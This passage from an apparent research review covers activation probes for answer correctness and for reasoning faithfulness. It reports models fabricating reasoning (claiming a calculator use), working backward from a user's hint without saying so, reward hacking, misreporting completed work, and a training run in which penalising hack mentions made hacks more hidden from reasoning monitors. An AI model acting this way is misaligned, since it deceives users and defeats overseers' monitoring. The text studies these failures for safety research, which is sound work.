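Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no general correspondence. They used data from Italian speakers who had judged invented words, for example by choosing whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer in meaning to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In a second experiment, the invented word came first and the two options were real words. They gave the same 100 items to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, using two versions of the prompt.

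Only one of the eight correlations between reasoning length and response time was statistically significant (r = 0.28, for o4-mini). If there were no real relationship and the tests were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance about a third of the time. Two further tests used items from the second experiment. o4-mini wrote more on items that divided people more evenly, but DeepSeek-R1 did not.

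Each correlation is based on 50 items, so a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant only slightly more than half the time. But the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies, because DeepSeek-R1's four correlations with response time average 0.02, compared with 0.33 in Arthur's study.

The tasks probably matter too. In Arthur's stories, people and models can both work out what each event would explain, so the same thing can make an item difficult for both. Judgements about invented words depend on how parts of a word resemble familiar ones, and extra reasoning may not help a model that doesn't pick up those resemblances. Chen, Loca and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may hide these resemblances. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian diminutive ending, but splits "silargloipe"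 into four pieces with no recognisable Italian meaning.

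## Reading correctness directly from activations

Researchers can train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The probe learns whatever pattern best separates right answers from wrong ones, so researchers don't have to start with an idea of what deep computation looks like and then compare it with accuracy, as they do when measuring depth. These probes usually do better than chance, and sometimes better than the model's stated confidence. However, much of their success comes from information also available without the activations, such as the question's difficulty or the response's wording.

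### Building and testing a probe

Researchers first have a model answer many questions with known answers and label each response as right or wrong. They then record the activations at a chosen layer and token of each response. The simplest probes compare averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, calculated one average vector for right answers and another for wrong ones. If w is the first average minus the second, and m is the point halfway between them, a new vector h gets the score

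score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where |w| is the length of w. Suppose the averages are (3, 4) for right answers and (0, 0) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (1.5, 2). The vector (3, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 0.9, and the positive sign places it on the side of the right answers.

The choice of token determines what the probe can detect. At the last token of the question, the model has not yet written anything, while at a token after the answer, the activations can also contain an evaluation of that answer. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best one, which is often near the middle of the network. They should choose the layer using questions that are not in the test data, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. They should also keep all responses to one question in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe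 can't score well by recognising questions it has already seen.

A probe also has to beat simpler predictors. If a model is right 70% of the time, always predicting "right" is 70% accurate. A stricter baseline uses features of the question, such as its topic, length and keywords. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of why this stricter baseline is needed. If a test combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can predict errors just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

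Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the test data changed. But the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it. The new data contained less information, and the model had kept about the same share of it.

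### Predicting answers to factual questions

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) report that activations from the first output token predict correctness with about 75% accuracy. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU.

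On TriviaQA, the probe at the best layer averaged 74% accuracy across the six models, compared with 63% for always predicting the more common outcome. The gain ranged from 5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B to more than 21 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The AUCs, which don't depend on how often a model is right, were between 0.62 and 0.77. Asking LLaMA 3 8B how confident it was in its answer worked better than the probe (78.9% accuracy against 75.9%), but the probe was more accurate for the other five models.

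A classifier that used logit-lens predictions from every layer reached higher AUCs on TriviaQA, between 0.75 and 0.85. Its most important features were the entropy of the last layer's prediction and the negative log-likelihood of the generated token at that layer, which both measure confidence in the output. Earlier layers alone still predicted correctness better than the last layer alone, so the activations seem to contain information about correctness beyond the model's final confidence.

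Liu and colleagues also tested a signal that resembles depth, which is how much each feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. They measured it as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the logit-lens predictions just before and just after the block. Its AUC was 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU, so this signal may be informative when a model has to recall an answer but nearly useless when it chooses from a list.

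A probe can predict correctness before the model starts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read activations at the last token of each question and predicted correctness on TriviaQA with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 across six models. For five of the six, a classifier that used only a separate model's numerical summary of the question did better. The highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while responses such as "I don't know" scored very low. The probe seems to detect how familiar the model is with the subject.

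### Predicting the outcome of mathematical reasoning

Mathematics is a harder test because the model may work for hundreds of tokens before it answers. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe on the last layer predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. A baseline combining entropy and length reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens. David concludes that reasoning models estimate their chances of success very early.

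Difficulty could explain much of this result. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one would therefore give an accuracy of 76.5% and an AUC of 0.77, without using any activations. When David tested the two groups separately, the probe's AUC after four tokens fell to 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. These figures may still partly reflect difficulty, which also varies within each group. Because the model answered each problem only once, the experiment can't show whether the probe would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem.

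Some responses marked wrong may just be unfinished, because David stopped every response at 512 tokens. Of the 1,500 responses, 566 reached that limit, many of them probably without giving an answer.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline that combined eleven features of the written text, including the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or changed direction. On hard mathematics problems, this baseline predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.78 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 8 billion. The probe reached 0.81 for both. Its advantage was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

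They also examined which errors the probe missed. For each wrong response, they restarted the model from several points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer. They considered the response lost from the first point where the success rate was 10% or lower and stayed there. For example, if the model succeeds in 5, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 of eight attempts at six successive points, the response is lost at the fifth point, not the third, because the fourth still led to some right answers.

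For the larger model, the probe gave at least a 50% probability of being right to 81% of the responses that one step had made unrecoverable, compared with 47% of the wrong responses that had stayed recoverable throughout. One example of an unrecoverable step is a sign error that spoils the rest of a derivation, which careful checking should catch. A second probe, trained with different labels and a different procedure, tended to score the unrecoverable responses lower than the recoverable ones. A correctness probe's score therefore depends on how researchers trained the probe as well as on the model's activations.

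### Two answers to the same question

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) compared right and wrong responses to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The task was to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

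An earlier version of the test gave the probe everything before the line with the final answer. But in one set of questions, 56% of the responses with a readable answer had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. Kirin therefore limited the probe to the first 48 tokens and excluded responses that had already given an answer.

In the first set of questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the baseline, the model's confidence in its tokens. In a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added features of the question to the baseline, including the number of steps in the proof. This baseline reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the improvement could be due to chance.

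Within questions, the probe did better than this baseline. It gave the correct response the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs that Kirin had set aside for testing, while the baseline managed 52%. However, the correct response also tended to state its answer later. The following figures cover all 237 pairs in the second set:

| Which response stated its answer first | Pairs | Correct response scored higher |
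|---|---|---|
| The wrong one | 185 (78%) | 76% |
| The correct one | 52 (22%) | 52% |
| All pairs | 237 | 71% |

Always choosing the response that answered later would be right in 78% of these pairs, more often than the probe. But if the probe detected only late answers, and did so equally well whether the correct response answered first or second, it would favour the correct response in just 24% of the pairs where that response answered first. It did so in 52% of them, which suggests that it also detects something besides timing, although 52 pairs are too few to be sure.

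Kirin notes that the pattern is consistent with the model hurrying toward a wrong answer. If so, the probe would be detecting a form of haste, and timing would be more than a nuisance variable. But an answer can also come late because the response restates the facts first. Researchers could test the haste explanation by making the model reason for longer before it answers and checking whether its accuracy rises.

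The activations may not be necessary to detect the pattern. A simple classifier based on the words and letter sequences in the question and in the same 48 tokens favoured the correct response in 76% of the 237 pairs. The result is also limited to one model and one task. The probe favoured the correct response in 53% of 253 pairs on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and in 57% of 102 pairs on the logic questions with a closely related model. Neither result was clearly different from chance.

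### Predicting whether reasoning will finish

Some reasoning models get stuck in loops and never reach an answer. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict this early. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output 200 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished 62% of its responses, and 90.3% of those were right, compared with 6.6% of the unfinished ones.

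At token 150, the best of the model's 28 layers gave an AUC of only 0.608 for predicting whether a response would finish. The researchers chose this layer using the same 200 responses that produced the score, which inflates the result. They also subtracted any AUC below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.45 became 0.55, which raises the scores of uninformative probes.

They compared a probe on a fixed middle layer with seven surface features, including prediction entropy and phrase repetition, to see what the activations added. At nine points between tokens 50 and 300, the probe had AUCs of 0.561 to 0.615, and the surface features had AUCs of 0.533 to 0.595. The probe's average advantage of 0.035 was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

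On these problems, knowing only whether each response had finished would predict correctness with an AUC of about 0.91. So when a token limit cuts off many responses, a correctness probe may mainly learn to predict which ones will run too long.

### Which controls a probe needs

Each alternative explanation calls for its own control:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Difficulty: the probe detects easy questions | Compare right and wrong responses to the same question |
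| Timing: right responses state their answers later | Compare responses that answer at about the same point |
| Length: long responses are wrong more often or get cut off | Use the same number of opening tokens, raise the limit and analyse unfinished responses separately |
| Output confidence: right answers have more probable tokens | Add entropy and token probabilities to the baseline |
| Leakage: the text already contains the answer | Stop reading before the first stated answer |

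Differences in difficulty can make a useless signal look good when researchers pool results across questions. Comparing responses to the same question removes this effect but leaves the other four problems in place. In Kirin's data, this comparison revealed that timing was important.

A control can also fail for technical reasons. Kirin's first combined probe compressed 24,576 activation values and a few surface features together. The surface features received almost no weight, so the combined probe performed like one using the activations alone. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and adding the surface features afterwards.

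### Which errors a model can correct

The best evidence that activations contain information missing from a model's output comes from a self-correction experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, although the model labeled 68% of its wrong answers as correct.

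The probe read the activations at the line break right after the first answer. Because each token attends only to earlier ones, the later request to check the answer could not affect these activations. In 856 cases, the model replaced a wrong answer, and about a third of the replacements were right. The probe predicted which replacements would be right with an AUC of 0.614, compared with 0.524 for the model's stated confidence. A combination of the model's confidence, token probabilities and verdict on its own answer did no better than chance (0.475).

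An AUC of 0.614 is still weak. The probe did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, reaching 0.774 compared with 0.568 for the combined baseline. The Gemma probe also remained useful after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer, so it probably detected more than familiarity with the subject.

A causal test showed that the model can use the information at the line break to detect errors. When the researchers replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, the model could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. These interventions did not test whether the model could correct its errors.

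This evidence comes closer to showing care than the other probe results, since the activations contain an evaluation that can affect the model's verdict. But the researchers explicitly asked for that verdict. A model that isn't asked for one might have the same information in its activations and never use it.

### Transfer to new subjects

A probe that detected correctness in general should work on subjects not in its training data. Probes often transfer between similar factual tasks but fail on different kinds of reasoning. A probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic. Its AUCs on the word problems in GSM8K were only 0.50 to 0.60.

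*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division across seven datasets. Probes transferred well between three sets of factual questions, but not to biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes relied on quite different directions in the activations, and probes trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh.

A probe's predictions can even reverse when it is applied to a new dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of invented facts. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain information about correctness, but in a different direction.

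*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A single probe trained on all of the paper's domains performed well on each one. This is consistent with the results of Azizian and colleagues, who left the target subject out of the training data, because one probe may be able to cover many subjects it was trained on and still fail on a new one.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer between datasets by removing shortcuts such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers received each word equally often, so the probe could not succeed using the answer or the word alone. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA fell from an AUC of 0.77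 on that dataset to 0.65 on HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA, which covers more obscure facts. The new probe scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65 on the same three datasets. Across three models, it transferred better in five of six tests.

However, this design doesn't fully remove the shortcuts. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long answers are wrong. A probe could learn that "True" is usually accurate after a short answer and "False" after a long one, and it would be right 70% of the time. The new probe was a small neural network, which can learn such combinations. It also used activations from a different token than the ordinary probe did, which could explain part of the improvement.

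### Correct answers without care

Even a perfect correctness probe would not show that a model had been careful, because its training labels record only whether each answer was correct. A lucky guess gets the same label as a recalled fact or a carefully checked calculation, while a careful answer based on a false memory is labelled wrong.

A high score from a correctness probe can even make it less likely that the model was careful. In the earlier invented example, where the model was careful mostly on hard questions, 39% of the right answers were careful (545 of 1,395), compared with 75% of the wrong ones (455 of 605). A perfect correctness probe would therefore give most of its high scores to answers produced without care.

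A probe may also detect information that the model never uses. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the activations, including taking the probe's own, and none consistently increased the number of right answers. These experiments were small, but they gave no sign that the model relies on this information.

A probe for care would need different labels. Researchers could collect correct answers to the same question, identify the ones in which the model had considered and rejected an alternative, and train a probe to distinguish them from the rest. Since every answer would be correct, the probe could not succeed by predicting correctness. Probes that detect whether a model took a shortcut are a step in this direction.

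## Whether written reasoning matches the computation behind it

A model's written reasoning can describe a calculation that never took place, or weigh alternatives after the answer is already fixed. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees that writing out reasoning makes models more accurate, but warns that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside them. Researchers can check the text against the model's activations. They have traced individual calculations, read the answer or forced the model to give one partway through the reasoning, and trained probes to detect shortcuts. In some cases, these methods have shown that the model invented its reasoning or worked backward from an answer, but being able to read an answer early doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning contributed nothing.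 Correctness probes don't compare the text with the activations, because they are trained only to predict whether an answer is right.

### Tracing three calculations

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a few arithmetic problems. Some needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, and others needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly.

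The researchers used attribution graphs. To build one, researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks that, like a sparse autoencoder, represents the blocks' activity with a few active features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "5" or "divide by 5". For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Removing the weak contributions leaves a graph of the main paths from the question to the answer.

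For the square root, the graph showed that the model calculated the answer, taking the root of 64 to arrive at 0.8. For the cosine, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing.

In the third case, the researchers told the model that the user had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 radians by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The actual cosine is about 0.755, so a real calculation rounded to one decimal place would also have given 0.8, but it would not have depended on the user's answer.

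When the team suppressed the features "4", "5" or "divide by 5" on the backward path, the model's response moved away from 0.8, so these features helped cause that answer. The researchers also ran a test that requires only the ability to send prompts to the model. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the cosine reasoning ended at the new suggestion, whereas the square root stayed the same despite some second-guessing. This test shows that the hint determines the cosine answer, and the graph shows how the hint does so.

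The evidence that the model calculated backward is stronger than the evidence that it guessed. The backward path is visible and responds to interventions, but the claim that the model guessed rests on finding no path in an incomplete graph. The model may have done something that the features don't capture, such as favouring certain digits because cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

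The method also leaves out how the model decides which earlier tokens to attend to, so it can't explain why the model used the hint. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, and they chose examples where the method worked. In many other cases it gave no satisfactory explanation. Failing to find a calculation behind an unfamiliar answer is therefore weak evidence that the model made the answer up.

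Probes can look for the same problem in many more responses. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that didn't mention the hint. Probes on the residual stream identified such cases even when the text didn't easily reveal them, and some predicted them before the model had written any reasoning. A hint probably has most influence when a model doesn't know the answer, so these probes might partly detect unfamiliar questions. Comparing questions on which the model is equally unsure without the hint would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of the hint.

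### When the final answer becomes readable

Another way to check written reasoning is to find out when the final answer first becomes available. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions had four options, and the researchers predicted the model's eventual choice from unfinished reasoning in three ways:

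- A probe read the activations up to that point. It learned how much weight to give each token, because probes that read only one token did little better than chance.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option.
- A text monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option that the text had settled on, or replied "N/A".

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the activations reveal the answer well before the text does. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

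To summarise the contrast, the researchers compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose over the course of a response. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 40% to 100%, the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. They found these average differences from the monitor:

| Model | Easy questions, probe | Easy questions, forced answer | Hard questions, probe | Hard questions, forced answer |
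|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on hard questions looks almost entirely genuine by this measure. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones. The measure also doesn't capture a constant lead. If the probe were 30 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout, both would rise equally fast and the difference would be zero, even though the text always lagged behind the activations.

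How easy a question is depends on the model, and a small model can need written reasoning for a question that a large one answers with little or none. Boppana and colleagues also used MMLU-Redux questions to test smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

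A model may also state its answer late as a matter of style. A writer who sets out all the evidence before naming a conclusion would look performative under this definition, because the monitor registers an answer only once the text settles on an option. The gap shows that the text is a poor guide to when the answer becomes available, which matters to anyone monitoring a model, but the intervening steps may still have had a purpose.

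### What an interrupted model can answer

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (August 2026), Carlon, Ginis and Algaba stopped five models at fixed points and measured how often the available answer was correct. The following results are for Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark with ten options per question. When a response finished before the limit, they used its own answer.

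| Reasoning allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Until the model finishes | 76.8% |

The model could answer half of the questions correctly without any written reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by another 26 percentage points. A benchmark average can therefore include many responses whose reasoning made no difference, along with others that depended on it. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy also rose when the model was stopped later. The model needed longer on this benchmark, and 18.7% of its responses were still unfinished after 8,192 tokens.

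Extra tokens could help just by giving the model more passes through its layers, regardless of their content. To test this, Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with an equally long passage it had written for a different question. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for GPT-OSS-20B. Shuffled or random tokens lowered accuracy less than reasoning about a different question did. The models therefore use the content of their reasoning, at least on average, although the effect may come mainly from questions they can't answer immediately.

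The study also shows that short reasoning isn't necessarily efficient. A prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning by 12–17%, but didn't consistently improve the answer available at a given point. A different instruction to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer raised accuracy at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of this gain came from finishing sooner, but when neither version had finished, the instructed one was still 2.7 percentage points more accurate.

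Comparing effort settings gives some evidence that long reasoning helps the model reach its answer. For two GPT-OSS models, answers from finished low-effort or medium-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length, though high effort could reach a higher final accuracy if allowed to finish. If the model had already had its answer before the high-effort reasoning, cutting that reasoning off should have reduced accuracy only slightly.

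Carlon and colleagues stress that these methods measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided". A model made to answer early has to give some answer, which may be a guess it would later have dropped. High confidence doesn't rule this out, because wrong early answers often received most of the probability.

### Empty reasoning or a good first guess

In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the model had written anything, a probe of its activations gave its eventual answer a probability above 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues describe this as probably performative.

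The other question was what a line of Python 3 code would output. The probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model corrected its answer to account for the version difference, and the probe's prediction changed too. Anyone who had treated 90% confidence as a final decision would have dismissed the rest of the response, including the correction, as written only for show.

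The repeated review of the "New World Order" options might also have changed the answer if it had revealed a problem. A review that could have changed the answer would count as care, even if the answer was right and stayed the same.

A simple calculation shows how far real checking can resemble empty reasoning. Suppose a model always makes a first guess and then checks it. The check corrects 80% of wrong guesses and never spoils a right one:

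| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| First guess is right | 90% | 40% |
| Check corrects the guess | 8% | 48% |
| First guess is also the final answer | 92% | 52% |
| Final answer is right | 98% | 88% |

The model checks equally well in both columns. But someone who could read its first guess would predict the final answer correctly 92% of the time on easy questions and 52% of the time on hard ones. The reasoning would therefore look performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. Better first guesses alone could explain the contrast that Boppana and colleagues found, and also their result for larger models.

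The researchers also had the monitor label steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered something or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses to easy questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe started at 90% confidence or higher and never fell below it. The labelled steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. The paper's abstract says these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the figures show only that they are about twice as common when the probe is less confident. The doubts in the most confident responses could be either checks that found nothing wrong or habitual phrases.

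The timing of written reconsiderations doesn't establish whether they cause changes in the model's answer or describe changes that have already happened. For DeepSeek-R1 on easy questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other periods, so the text may have described an earlier change. This pattern didn't hold for hard questions. In GPT-OSS-120B, written doubts tended to come before the shifts, which would fit a model that changes its answer because of what it writes. All of these results varied substantially with the number of steps the researchers examined.

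*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), by Qian, Liu and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that hesitation can help models answer correctly. Much as Yauw and colleagues later did, they looked for peaks, the tokens most closely related to the correct answer. In six reasoning models, peaks made up no more than 5% of tokens, and the words decoded from them were often "Wait", "Hmm", "So" or "Therefore". Preventing the models from writing such words clearly reduced their accuracy on mathematics problems, whereas blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect.

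This is a causal test, but it doesn't isolate checking, because "So" and "Therefore" also connect ordinary steps. The comparison is fair only if the other blocked tokens were about as common, since a model loses little when it can't use words it would rarely write. Yauw and colleagues also found that the peaks were unstable when they repeated the same problems.

Qian and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect more information to mean fewer errors. In simplified form, their upper limit is

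error rate ≤ ½ × (initial uncertainty about the answer − information supplied by the activations)

With four equally likely answers, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. If the activations supply 1.5 bits, the error rate is at least 7%, and at most 25% if the model makes the best possible use of the information. A model that ignored the information could do much worse, so these limits can't show that the reasoning was careful.

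A direct test would give the model a wrong first guess. Researchers could take easy questions on which the probe gives a confident prediction from the start, patch in activations that favour a wrong option, and let the model reason as usual. If the reasoning checks the guess, the model should often recover the right answer, and less often when it has to answer immediately. If the reasoning only justifies the guess, the model should argue for the wrong option, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the user's hint.

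### Probes for shortcuts

Models that work as agents can take a different kind of shortcut called reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. For example, a model might find the answer key or exploit a bug in the grading program. Because the work passes, the score and final answer may not reveal the shortcut.

Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, published *Models know when they're reward hacking* in September 2026. The paper examined three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts on three benchmarks for agents. Examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution word for word from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. These differ in seriousness, so the rates depend heavily on what counts as a hack.

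To find an internal signal, the researchers compared average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests but not in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but hid information in the map that it would need to recreate the photograph. Neither passage resembles a coding exercise, which suggests the direction represents something like cheating in general, not just a feature of the original code examples.

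Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that language models miss when monitoring the written reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. How useful these probes are in practice depends on how often they raise false alarms. If 50–96% of attempts are hacks, a detector that flags every attempt catches every hack and is right at least half the time.

Suppose a probe catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. These invented rates have very different consequences depending on how common hacking is:

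| Hacks per 1,000 attempts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

A probe that performs well on a benchmark full of cheating could therefore raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

The signal is also not enough to show that models "know" they are cheating. A model might activate the same direction when it considers a shortcut and rejects it, or when it reads about someone else's cheating. The global workspace experiments showed that a concept can be readable from activations without affecting the task. A good test would be to run the probe on attempts in which the model mentions a shortcut but then does the work properly. A probe for actual hacking should score these attempts low.

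Simple text searches can sometimes detect reward hacking as well as probes do. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on arithmetic problems with a deliberate loophole in the grading program. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did searches for telltale strings in the output. The model had learned only obvious hacks, so the result is weak evidence about subtle ones, for which a probe would be most useful.

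Misreported work may be one of the harder cases to detect. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent what they have done without any sign in their reasoning of a plan to deceive. In a typical passage, the model just says it will summarize the work. The study did not determine whether models intend to deceive or have a habit that results in deception. It also found that models that cheat more on tasks tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. If misreporting is such a habit, the model may have no internal representation of cheating for a probe to detect.

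### Penalising what a model writes

Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In October 2026, Google described a training run that penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main findings Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. As training progressed, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But characteristics associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of its hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

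To see what these figures could mean together, suppose the model starts with 100 hacks and the total rises by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of silent hacks quadruples, while the number of openly discussed ones falls only slightly. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to characteristics associated with hacking, not a count of hacks. Still, someone who tracked only the words in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

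Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the model's reasoning wasn't visible during training. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison supports that conclusion, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model or under a different penalty.

Activations could help detect the silent hacks, but only if the penalty leaves the internal signal intact. Researchers could test this by running a shortcut probe on versions of the model saved throughout such a run. If the probe still detected silent hacks just as often while the written mentions declined, it would provide information that the text no longer does. Developers would then have to avoid training the model to lower the probe's score, since that could teach it to hack in ways the probe doesn't detect.

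## Using a depth signal to choose answers, stop early or warn users

A depth signal could be useful even if it doesn't measure how carefully a model answers. If the signal tends to be higher for correct answers, a system could use it to choose between several answers, stop generating a weak one early or warn a user about a doubtful one. Researchers have used depth signals to select answers to mathematics, science and programming questions, with mostly modest gains. Warning users is harder because the system has to judge a single answer instead of comparing several answers to the same question.

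### Choosing among 48 responses

Chen and colleagues built a selection method called Think@n on the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens whose predictions settle in the last layers. It has four steps for each question:

1. The model starts 48 responses.
2. After 50 tokens, the system ranks the responses by their ratio so far.
3. It stops the 24 responses with the lowest ratios and lets the other 24 finish.
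4. It returns the most common answer among the finished responses.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary majority vote over all 48 responses. They also tried ranking the first 50 tokens by self-certainty, which needs only the model's final predictions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten trials, with GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort:

| Model and benchmark | Vote over all 48 | Top half by self-certainty | Top half by ratio (Think@n) |
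|---|---|---|---|
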